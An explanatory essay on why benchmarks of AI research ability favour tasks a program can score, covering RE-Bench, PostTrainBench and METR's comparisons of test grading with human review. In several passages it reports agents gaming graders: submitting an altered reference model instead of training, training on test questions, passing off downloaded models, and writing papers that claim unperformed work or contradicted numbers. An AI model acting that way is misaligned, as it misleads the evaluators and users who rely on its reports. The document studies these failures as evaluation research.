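# How benchmarks of AI research ability favor tasks that a program can score

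## Why benchmarks of research ability are built from tasks a program can score

A benchmark of AI research ability is a fixed set of research tasks with a fixed way of grading the results. Evaluators use it to measure how much of a machine-learning researcher's work AI systems can do. The results feed into forecasts of when AI systems might carry out AI research by themselves, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes as a goal of frontier AI companies in general. The results also matter for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. That field is pre-paradigmatic, meaning its researchers have not yet agreed on its basic questions, methods and standards of success.

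In most of these benchmarks a program grades the work, so each task must have a result that a program can check, such as the running time of some code or the error of a trained model on fresh data. Plenty of research has no such result. For example, a program can't score the useful work of a researcher who spends a month finding out that a question made no sense.

In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, describes what usually happens to a benchmark. Its builders assemble tasks, run a model on them and count the successes. Models do badly at first, but scores rise as developers improve the models. Eventually the benchmark saturates, which means that models get everything right except a few tasks that contain errors.

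### What an agent does, and what grades it

The system being tested is usually an agent, a language model that can run commands, write code, read the output and continue until it submits its work or runs out of time. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) turned five recent conference papers into tasks for such agents. One of the papers proposed a better way to split materials-science text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The agent receives the paper's datasets, its evaluation code and the older methods used for comparison, but not the paper's own method. A written description tells the agent to raise F1, a standard accuracy measure, on 12 language tasks such as spotting named entities, and includes a results table with a blank space for the agent's method. The agent has 12 hours and can spend $10 on language model API calls. During that time,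 it can run the grading script, look at the score, change its method and try again.

AIRS-Bench, which *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes and uses in its experiments, consists of 20 machine-learning tasks from published papers. For each task, the agent gets a training dataset, a set of test inputs and 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor, but no baseline code. The tasks are scored in different units, so the final score, though exact, depends on a fair number of choices by the builders. They first convert each result s to −log10(|s − s_opt|), where s_opt is the best possible score. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, going from 0.9 to 0.99 then earns as much as going from 0 to 0.9. They then rescale the converted result against the worst score any agent reached and the best published one.

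A scorer is whatever turns a piece of work into a grade. A task is automatically scorable if a program can grade its result without human judgment, as ResearchGym's scorer does. The scorer can also be a language model with a rubric. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used one in *Into the Unknown* because an unanswered question has no reference answer. They asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and to state the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. A grading agent then checked 135 AI-written follow-ups against those conditions one by one, and none met them all. People can also be scorers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), researchers with an unpublished paper graded an agent's attempt at their own research question.

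### The case for a program as scorer

Kirgis and colleagues criticize relying on automatic scoring alone, but they grant that it is objective, repeatable and cheap to scale. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators run each model six times on every task, or about 1,000 runs per model. If an expert needed an hour to grade each run, grading one model would take roughly half a working year.

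Human time is already the main expense in building many benchmarks, so builders have little desire to pay people for grading as well. Many benchmarks include a human baseline, the result that skilled people reach on the same task under stated time and resources, and baselines for longer tasks are more expensive. A forum post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its own suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take people eight hours or more.

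Human graders are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent some papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Graders this erratic would struggle to tell similar models apart. A deterministic program gives the same work the same grade every time, so evaluators can directly compare this year's model with last year's. Language models would be cheap graders, but Garikaparthi and colleagues decided against them, arguing that superficial novelty can skew their grades and that those grades correlate poorly with how ideas turn out in experiments.

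Scoring programs can still be unreliable. METR's *Bounty*, an early public call for tasks that METR later replaced with newer guidance, asked for tasks that were "ideally" automatically scorable, but said METR would strongly prefer a robust rubric applied by hand to an unreliable scoring program. In one of its examples, an agent has to answer a research question from a folder of documents. Scoring is simple if the answer is short and unambiguous, but it may be difficult to make such a task hard enough without making the scoring subjective. In the January 2026 revision, METR dropped 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, an agent could cheat easily or the scoring function had errors.

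Convenience is only one of three reasons Rein gives for METR's focus on software. The risks that most worry METR involve software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, and AI developers concentrate on those areas. It is also much easier to check a model's output there than to check whether a story is any good.

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely quoted measure to come out of this approach. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR has skilled people attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the model on the same tasks, fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model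 can work alone. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each task of that length. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. As of early 2026, the tasks came from RE-Bench (seven research-engineering tasks with numerical scores), HCAST (a larger software suite) and some short software problems. METR describes them all as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can evaluate.

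### What goes wrong, in three separate ways

People who distrust benchmark scores often say that benchmarks "only measure what is measurable", which conflates three effects with different causes and remedies.

Work without a score never enters the benchmark, because builders exclude it when they select tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers that had won distinctions at 2025 conferences. A language model filled in a card for each paper, marking its evaluation as objective if the paper was "not a survey, position, analysis, understanding, proof, etc." Filters on these cards left 90 papers, and manual checks left five. The selection also removed papers that needed heavy computing or lacked code or data, so the drop from 1,387 to five doesn't measure how much machine-learning research lacks a score. But a paper whose whole contribution was to explain why something happens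 was excluded, however good it was.

Scoring by program can also restrict what an agent gets to decide within a task. In *BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark, a program compares the agent's output with that of a published study. The paper explains that the prompt therefore has to name the analyses and the method, because an agent that chose a different but valid method might lose marks for a difference in format or scale. As a result, the agent no longer has to decide which analyses or questions are worth pursuing, which the paper lists as a limitation. The pattern looks similar in AI research. Chan and colleagues divide the work into finding and prioritizing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results, and they observe that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering.

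Even when a task can be scored by a program, the score captures only part of what makes the work good. The instructions for the tokenization task ask for novel ideas, but the grader computes F1, so an agent that tuned an old method would get the same mark as one that reached the same F1 with a new method. ResearchGym runs a second program to look for cheating, but tuning an old method is not cheating. METR has found that agents' results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of by algorithm. In Lee and colleagues' study, 114 of the 135 follow-up papers failed an integrity check, most often because a paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that the agent's own records contradicted. A program that read only the headline figure of such a paper could not have detected these problems. Grading errors can also go against the agent, as when a valid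 alternative method loses marks in *BixBench3*.

The remaining effect comes from training and would persist even if every scorer were perfect. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. In the version that made chatbots helpful, a second model, trained on people's preferences, supplies the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a variant that replaces the second model with a checking program. The model receives a fixed reward if the program confirms that its output is correct, and nothing otherwise. A benchmark task that a program can score has the form this training needs. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its time horizons, METR concluded that an evaluator would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do in order to make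 gradable tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance at all.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Wei names five properties that help. People agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by quality instead of only passing or failing. Each property allows more training steps, with more information in each. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much stronger on verifiable tasks than on others.

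Wei's evidence is weaker than the mechanism. Wei argues that most benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. That leaves almost no hard-to-verify benchmarks on which to check whether AI did worse. Epoch AI, a research group, faced the same gap in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* It found faster progress on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers easily, and warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. The mechanism seems sound to me as far as it goes. MIT Technology Review's reporting, as summarized in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*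 (2026), gives choosing a new research direction as a case where success is too ill-defined or too slow to confirm for this kind of training to work easily.

Rein accepts that focusing on areas where developers concentrate their efforts can lead to overestimates. But Rein argues that if the training methods are general, developers may find it fairly easy to extend them to other work once there is a commercial reason to. How far skill carries over from checkable to uncheckable work has to be measured, and a benchmark made only of checkable tasks cannot measure it.

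### How large the overstatement is

A little arithmetic helps here. Suppose that a share p of research work is automatically scorable, that an agent succeeds at this work with probability s, and that it succeeds at the rest with probability u. Its success over research as a whole is

ps + (1 − p)u.

Anyone who reads the benchmark score s as the agent's ability at research in general overstates that ability by

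s − [ps + (1 − p)u] = (1 − p)(s − u).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program can score a share p = 0.4 of research work, and that an AI system's success rate is s = 0.8 on that share and u = 0.3 on the rest. Its overall success rate is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. The benchmark score is 0.8, which overstates overall success by 0.3. The true value of p is unknown, and it depends on whether one counts hours, decisions or the value of the results. For example, choosing the question may take an afternoon but determine whether the next six months of work are worth anything.

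The program's score may also exceed true success on scorable work by an amount m, because it doesn't measure everything that makes the work good. If s is true success on scorable work, the benchmark overstates overall success by m + (1 − p)(s − u). Leaving work out makes 1 − p larger than zero, incomplete grading contributes m, and training on checkable tasks widens s − u. A better grader shrinks m but doesn't change the other term. If m is 0.1 and s is 0.7, the benchmark still shows 0.8, but overall success falls to 0.46 and the overstatement grows to 0.34.

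Averages also overstate what the agent can do, because they treat research as a set of separate jobs in which failing at one doesn't affect the others. A real project often needs both scorable and unscorable steps in sequence, such as finding a worthwhile question and then getting an experiment to work. If success at each step is independent, the chance of succeeding at both is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The table varies the invented numbers while keeping p at 0.4 and m at zero.

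| Invented case | s | u | Average over all work | Overstatement | Both steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Perfect at scorable work | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Better at the rest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

Perfecting the scorable step raises the benchmark score from 0.8 to the maximum of 1.0, but it raises the two-step project's chance of success only from 0.24 to 0.30. The 0.24 figure relies on the simplifying assumption that success at one step is independent of success at the other. If the two successes tend to occur together, the figure could be as high as 0.3, and if they tend to exclude each other, it could be as low as 0.1. Retries also complicate the estimate, because an agent with a scoring program can detect that an experiment failed and run it again, but it has no comparable signal that the question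 was a poor one.

### When the bias vanishes or reverses

The term (1 − p)(s − u) is zero if all research is scorable or if the agent does equally well on both kinds of work. It is negative if u exceeds s, which is possible. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts, so models are not necessarily weak at everything that resembles judgment.

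A more common reason for a reversal is that builders choose hard tasks. According to the January 2026 note, METR, like most developers, builds its suite mainly from tasks that current models can't yet do but that models might manage within a year or two, and the note acknowledges possible selection bias. A new benchmark of this kind understates what models can do even within scorable work, which makes m negative in the formula. Suppose the invented agent with s = 0.8 and u = 0.3, whose overall success is 0.5, scores 0.2 on a new benchmark of difficult tasks. This benchmark understates the agent's research ability by 0.3, the same amount by which the earlier one overstated it.

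Scores on ResearchGym started low, with a GPT-5 agent beating the supplied baselines in only 1 of 15 runs. The benchmark leaves out papers whose method improved on earlier ones by only a point or two, since a gain that small is hard to tell from noise. That choice probably made the remaining targets harder to reach, but it had nothing to do with whether a program could score them.

This understatement shrinks as models improve, and a benchmark near saturation can instead overstate their ability, because a score close to the maximum doesn't reflect work the benchmark left out. By January 2026, METR had relatively few tasks left that the latest models could not do. Measuring ability in units of human time partly avoids this problem by placing models on one scale across easy and hard tasks, but the result still depends on the mix of tasks. When METR changed its suite that month, its estimate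 of how quickly the time horizon had doubled since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it added them without rigid selection criteria. Every task in both suites could be scored automatically, so these shifts are separate from any effect of excluding work that a program can't score. In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, it added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

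## RE-Bench: seven research-engineering tasks with numerical scores

METR released RE-Bench, the Research Engineering Benchmark, in November 2024. It consists of seven machine-learning tasks, each with a numerical score. METR also had human experts attempt the tasks to compare people with AI agents.

The results are outdated, since the agents ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are now several generations old. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table of pass rates from METR's published logs, lists o1-preview as passing about 1% of the time, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. The rise was uneven: GPT-5.2 passed slightly less often than GPT-5. To pass, a run had to reach a threshold that METR set from the human results, according to a reader's notes on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time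 horizon. The design is worth studying because evaluators still build tasks this way.

### The tasks

In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Beth Barnes of METR says that METR selected optimization and prediction problems, in which "you're trying to make a number go up". Neev Parikh, also of METR, went through all seven tasks in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. In the table, loss is a model's prediction error, so lower is better.

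| Task | What the agent has to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Write a faster graphics-processor program for a given function | Running time |
| Fine-tuning script | Speed up a script that gives a language model further training, without changing what the script does | Running time |
| Scaling laws | Predict the best settings for a training run from much smaller runs | Loss |
| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without using division or exponentiation | Loss |
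| Corrupted embeddings | Repair a model with damage to the layer that turns tokens into numbers | Loss |
| Question answering | Train GPT-2, a small 2019 model, to answer questions better | How often a larger model prefers its answers to a baseline's |
| Rust scaffolding | Write prompts and supporting code so that GPT-3.5 solves programming-contest problems in the language Rust | Success on the problems |

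Some of these tasks resemble everyday work at AI companies. In the scaling-laws task, the agent may train only models that need fewer than 10^16 arithmetic operations, and it must find the best trade-off between two settings for a run of 5 × 10^16. Companies face the same problem at a far larger scale, since they can't afford to repeat their biggest training runs. Other tasks are more like puzzles. Nobody needs a language model that avoids division, as Parikh admits, but the ban rules out the standard methods, so the agent has to work out a substitute. In the embeddings task, the entries have been shuffled, so the numbers for "dog" now belong to another token. The agent knows only that the layer is damaged, and it gets a smaller, intact model to work from.

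The kernel task is the clearest example of the format. A kernel is a low-level program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The agent receives a function to compute and a simple, slow implementation that computes it correctly. It can look things up on the internet and rewrite the implementation however it likes, for example by rearranging data in memory so that the processor spends less time waiting for it. Tests check that the new kernel still computes the right function, and a timer measures how fast it runs. The agent can ask for its score at any point and try again. METR's own solution and the best human and AI entries all used Triton, a language for writing kernels. METR's paper on the benchmark reports that one agent's kernel was faster than any of the human experts'.

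METR chose the function to speed up, and the agent cannot change it. An engineer at an AI company would usually have to find out which part of a system was slow, and decide whether speeding it up was worth a week's work, before writing any Triton code.

Scoring by tests and running time can also reward a bad solution. In the fine-tuning script task, METR tests whether the script still produces a trained model. One agent skipped the training and submitted an altered copy of the reference model, which met the task's criteria. Parikh notes that METR had not prompted the agent to deceive anyone.

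### Putting seven measures on one scale

Seconds and losses don't average, so METR converts each raw result x into a score:

score = (x − x_start) / (x_reference − x_start).

The starting solution given to the agent scores 0, and a reference solution written by the task's designer scores 1. The designer is usually an expert in the area who has spent several days to a week on the task. If the starting script takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 50, a script that takes 75 seconds scores (75 − 100)/(50 − 100) = 0.5, and one that takes 25 seconds scores 1.5.

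Parikh agreed that this is roughly how the scale works, but the scores need careful interpretation. A score of 1 marks how well one designer did in about a week, so higher scores are possible. If the designer had got the script down to 40 seconds, the 75-second script would score 0.42 instead of 0.5. Scores also depend on the choice of raw measure. If it were the logarithm of the running time, which rewards each halving equally, 25 seconds would score 2 instead of 1.5. Early gains are also much easier than later ones because METR deliberately left easy improvements in each starting solution, so an agent that goes from 0.4 to 0.8 has more than doubled its achievement in any ordinary sense.

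### Best-of-k, and who was ahead

METR gave people and agents equal time, because varying the money spent on labor and on computing separately would have complicated the human tests. Given eight hours, an agent could work straight through or make 16 separate 30-minute attempts and keep the highest score. The second method is called best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts. To estimate its result, METR drew k runs at random from all those it had recorded, took the best score, repeated this many times and averaged the best scores.

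The agents of 2024 did much better with sixteen fresh starts than with one long run. They had working code within about 15 minutes but then got stuck trying the same approach over and over. The best attempt length was 30 minutes for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two hours for o1-preview.

If one attempt has a probability q of reaching some target, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts reaches it is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q = 0.1 and k = 16, that is about 0.81. But the agent still has to identify a successful attempt to submit. If it picked at random, its chance would still be 0.1, so the entire gain comes from having a reliable score to choose by. A researcher with 16 draft explanations of a strange result has no such score. Parikh names a reliable score as a condition for best-of-k to work, along with an environment that one can reset after a failed attempt.

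The human baseline comes from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The experts were professional contacts of METR's staff, graduate students from strong programs, and applicants in the late stages of METR's hiring process. METR assigned them tasks that fitted their experience and let them use the internet and AI chatbots. According to METR's paper, 82% of the attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution.

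Whether people or agents scored higher depended on the time allowed. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. People spend roughly the first two hours reading and learning the task, which helps them later.

The two-hour human figure in this comparison comes from the first two hours of METR's eight-hour attempts. People who knew they had only two hours would probably have read less and submitted something sooner, so the agents' fourfold lead is likely too large. The 32-hour human figure is the best result from four people who each worked separately for eight hours, so it leaves out what one person working for four days could learn from the first day's mistakes.

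An agent used about $123 of tokens in eight hours, roughly a fifteenth of what METR paid a person for the same time. Agents given 64 hours came close to the experts' eight-hour average score, but they used many more GPU hours.

Parikh also says that METR put little effort into getting the best out of the models, and expected better prompts and tools to raise their scores a lot. The human experts were good but probably not the best in the world, since METR could not recruit the top GPU engineers at Nvidia or many of those at the leading AI companies. Agents placed between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the human results, and Parikh suspects they would have ranked lower against a stronger group of experts.

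### What the selection criteria leave out

METR had sensible reasons for each of its criteria, and each one excludes some research.

METR wanted tasks with a high ceiling, so that even an excellent solution could be improved. This suits tasks scored by running time or loss, but it rules out questions with a definite answer, such as whether a certain kind of training data causes a certain behavior, because nothing is left to improve once someone has settled them. METR also wanted a low floor, meaning that participants should make some visible progress early on, because it could learn nothing from scores that were all zero. This rules out research that takes months before anything works.

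Practical limits also shaped the tasks. No task could use more than eight GPUs, and participants had eight hours, which excludes problems that appear only in very large models and experiments that take a week to produce a result. To keep agents from reciting memorized solutions, METR gave tasks unusual twists, which favors self-contained puzzles over the more ordinary work of extending a published method whose code is online. People and agents also had to work in the same environment under the same rules, so each task is mostly contained in one codebase and doesn't depend on colleagues, a company's accumulated knowledge or a system that other people are using.

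Suppose a researcher spends three weeks showing that a popular test for dishonesty in language models actually detects a style of writing. Other researchers would want to know this, but a suite built on METR's criteria would exclude this project. Whether the test detects style is a yes-or-no question, so one answer can't be 20% better than another, and the first two weeks of work may produce nothing that a program could reward.

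### What passing and failing show

On a cautious reading, failure on RE-Bench is evidence that an agent cannot automate research, but success is not evidence that it can. Research includes this kind of engineering and much else, so an agent that can't speed up a script, even with a clock and a set of tests to guide it, is unlikely to manage all of it.

The second half is too strong as a matter of probability. Let a be the chance that an agent that can automate research would pass, and b the chance that an agent that cannot would pass anyway. A pass multiplies the odds that the agent can automate research by a/b, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b), so passing is some evidence of that ability whenever a is larger than b. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a = 0.95 and an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent can automate research.

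| Chance that an unable agent passes (b) | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 10.5% | 5% |

When few agents pass, a pass is quite informative and a failure is nearly conclusive. Once most agents pass whether or not they can automate research, neither result provides much information. Developers raise b when they train models on this type of task, and some researchers now produce such tasks in bulk. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates tasks in which agents train other models. Records of the agents' work can then serve as training data to build the skill into the model itself.

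The first half of the argument is stronger, but it depends on *a* being close to 1, and an able agent can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. o1-preview did much better in AIDE, an open-source program that searches through a tree of solutions, than in METR's simpler setup. Anyone who had tried only METR's setup would have underrated the model. Failures also go out of date quickly. Parikh said in December 2024 that it would not be very surprising if agents matched people at eight hours by the end of 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, which passed 62% of the time, came out in November 2025.

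Once models score near the maximum on a test, companies can no longer use it to show that their models are not yet dangerous. Hjalmar Wijk, RE-Bench's first author, made this point about Anthropic's own tests of AI research ability in a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*. He wrote that all of the tests were close to saturation, and that the company had offered very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration of AI research in the near future.

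Similar benchmarks partly test how far success carries over. MLE-bench, from OpenAI, uses past Kaggle contests to build the most accurate model for a dataset. CORE-Bench has agents reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) leaves more to the agent. It gives the agent a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and names a test on which to raise that model's score. The agent has ten hours on one GPU and no starting code or training data. In March 2026 the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% over four base models and seven tests, while the versions that the models' developers had trained for general use averaged 51.1%. The base models alone averaged 7.5%, or 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt, so adding examples could achieve most of the agent's gain without any training.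 By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.5% for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, against 44.8% for the developer's version, though on only one of the four base models.

The model that passed 97% of RE-Bench runs fell far short on PostTrainBench, which also has a numerical score. The two results aren't directly comparable, because RE-Bench measured the model against what individuals did in eight hours, while PostTrainBench measured it against the work of expert teams with thousands of GPU hours. Still, the gap suggests that success on RE-Bench is weak evidence of skill at less tightly specified engineering, let alone at choosing a research question.

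The individual PostTrainBench results are more revealing than the average because they show that agents sometimes beat the developers when the target was narrow. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of function calling, which means producing correctly formatted requests to other software, while Google's own version got 67%. Google wanted a model that was good at many things, but the agent had to improve it only at function calling. In *TrainExplorer*'s November results, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 93.5% on function calling, against 84% for the developer's version, but only 13.6% on creative writing, against 49.2%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. Rank and colleagues use a language model to look for cheating, and they give any run it flags only the base model's score.

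### From testing agents to comparing tools

METR now combines tasks that have a numerical target with other kinds of work. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, the five tasks included a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe research-relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

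The task of speeding up a fine-tuning script has also been used to compare how much different AI models help people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave people eight hours of active working time to make such a script run faster. They randomly assigned each person to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

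The pilot compares two models instead of comparing AI with no AI, which is attractive given the problems in an earlier METR experiment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more software developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. This probably made AI look less helpful than it was. The researchers also had trouble measuring the time developers spent on each task when several agents were working at once. Using a fixed task with a fixed allowance of human time avoids this second problem.

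The high ceiling that METR wanted in 2024 is useful here because Opus 4.6 had already passed nearly every RE-Bench run, so a pass rate could hardly have separated it from a stronger model. Running time still can, because there is usually a faster script to find. More fundamentally, Bravansky and Mahamud could tell when the Fable 5 group had caught up only because a continuous score put both groups' work on one scale. If the task had been to explain why a training run failed, they could not have identified when one group's half-finished explanation equaled the other's.

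The figure of 1.8 applies to this task and is a much weaker guide to the speed-up on a whole project. Suppose work like this takes up 40% of a project's time and the newer model gives no extra help with the rest. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4/1.8 = 0.82 of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.2. Even if the scorable work took no time, the speed-up would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

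## The same code graded by tests and by people

A program graded both people and agents on RE-Bench. To find out what such a program misses, a second scorer has to grade the same work. In August 2025, METR tried this with ordinary software tasks by running hidden tests on an agent's code, then having its staff read the code and judge whether a real project could use it.

### Eighteen issues and two scorers

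The tasks were 18 issues, or requests for a change, from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000. Human developers had already resolved all of them, taking 20 minutes to four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours.

METR knew these times because the issues came from its trial of developer productivity. In that trial, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In the follow-up, which many developers declined to join, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with newer tools, but it considers this estimate unreliable.

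The agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the human fix. It had to submit its work as a pull request, a proposed code change for the project's maintainers to review and merge. METR then ran the tests that the human developer had written for the same issue. The agent never saw these tests, so it couldn't tailor its code to them. METR threw out several runs in which the agent found the human's solution on GitHub.

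METR randomly picked one run for each of the 18 issues and manually reviewed 15 of those runs. Reviewers looked for five kinds of problem and counted a submission as mergeable only if it had none.

The agent passed all of the human-written tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its runs. Of the 15 submissions METR reviewed, four passed the tests and none were ready to merge. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix a submission, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The quickest fix to a passing submission would take an estimated 15 minutes.

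Those 26 minutes are about a third of the 1.3 hours the human developers needed for the whole job. So a passing submission could still save time if a maintainer could read it and find its faults in less than the remaining 50 minutes or so.

### What passing the tests predicted

The table converts METR's percentages into numbers of submissions. Linting means running automatic checks for style and likely mistakes.

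| Problem | Among the 11 that failed the tests | Among the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 (of 9 that needed it) | 3 |
| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other code quality problems | 7 | 2 |

With one exception, the tests separated code that worked from code that didn't, but they predicted very little else. Excluding problems with core functionality, the 11 failing submissions had 33 problems and the four passing ones had 12, an average of three per submission in both groups. Four submissions are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but these results don't suggest that agents that get the code working also tend to get the rest right.

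A program could have caught some of these problems. In its prompt, METR told the agent to run any linting steps it found in the project, but 11 of the 15 submissions still had formatting, linting or typing errors. A benchmark builder could easily add those checks to the scorer. It is much harder to write a program that recognizes verbose code or code that the next developer will struggle to change.

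### One function, written twice

One stdlib-js issue asked for a function that returns part of a string of text. JavaScript already has a command for this, but it can cut an emoji in half, because a computer may store one visible symbol as several characters. The new function had to count grapheme clusters, the units that a reader sees as single characters. Given emoji of a tulip, a slice of pizza and a pointing hand, it should return the pizza when told to start at position 1 and stop before position 2, since counting begins at zero. The human developer wrote 26 tests, including some with Hindi and Chinese text, skin-tone emoji and negative positions.

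The agent's function passed the tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human's. The human version counts the clusters by calling a function already in the library. The agent instead wrote a helper that finds every boundary between clusters, and computed the count from those boundaries. It also added type checks for all three inputs, which METR considered redundant. Maintainers who merged this code would have to maintain the extra counting code for no benefit. The submission also had formatting problems and lacked adequate tests and documentation, so it failed four of the five criteria. METR estimated that fixing everything would take 15 minutes.

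In another task, the issue asked for a function that applies an operation to every item in an array. The agent's version then returned the array, while the human's returned nothing. None of the six tests checked the return value, and METR's reviewer thought the instructions were unclear about which version was right.

### How far to trust fifteen reviews

The finding that no submission was mergeable is based on very few cases, especially of code that passed the tests. If half of all passing submissions were mergeable, a random sample of four would still all fail review one time in 16. The study shows that passing code can need substantial repair, but its sample is too small to estimate how often.

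Several features of the design probably made the gap look larger than it usually is. Both projects are mature, have hundreds of contributors and set high standards for documentation and testing, unlike many software projects. The agent was basic, and METR spent only a few hours improving its instructions. A reminder to write documentation might have removed one fault from most submissions. The reviewers were METR staff, not the original developers, and they knew an AI system had written the code. They didn't grade any human submissions the same way, so nobody knows how many would have passed.

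The choice of issues may have had the opposite effect. METR kept only issues for which the original developer had written plenty of good tests. With thinner tests, more faulty code would pass. Issues that can be tested thoroughly may also be more clearly defined than most, which would help an agent whether tests or people grade its code. So even within software, METR had to select work that tests could score before it could study the problems those tests didn't catch.

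### Asking the maintainers

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) fixed several of these weaknesses. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real software issues, with solutions graded by tests. METR paid four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written pull requests, covering 95 issues and five models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It mixed in 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each one.

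The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human pull requests, even though the projects had originally merged all of them. METR treats 68% as the highest rate any contributor could expect and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its work accepted gets 50%. The adjustment is reasonable if maintainers reject good AI code about as often as good human code.

After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even with it, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes when tests determined success and about 8 minutes when maintainers did.

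The two rejection rates aren't directly comparable, because these changes were much smaller. The human solutions altered about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. Ignoring them would not have made any of the 15 submissions from 2025 acceptable, because each had at least three of the five problems.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments, and better prompting might have fixed many of the faults.

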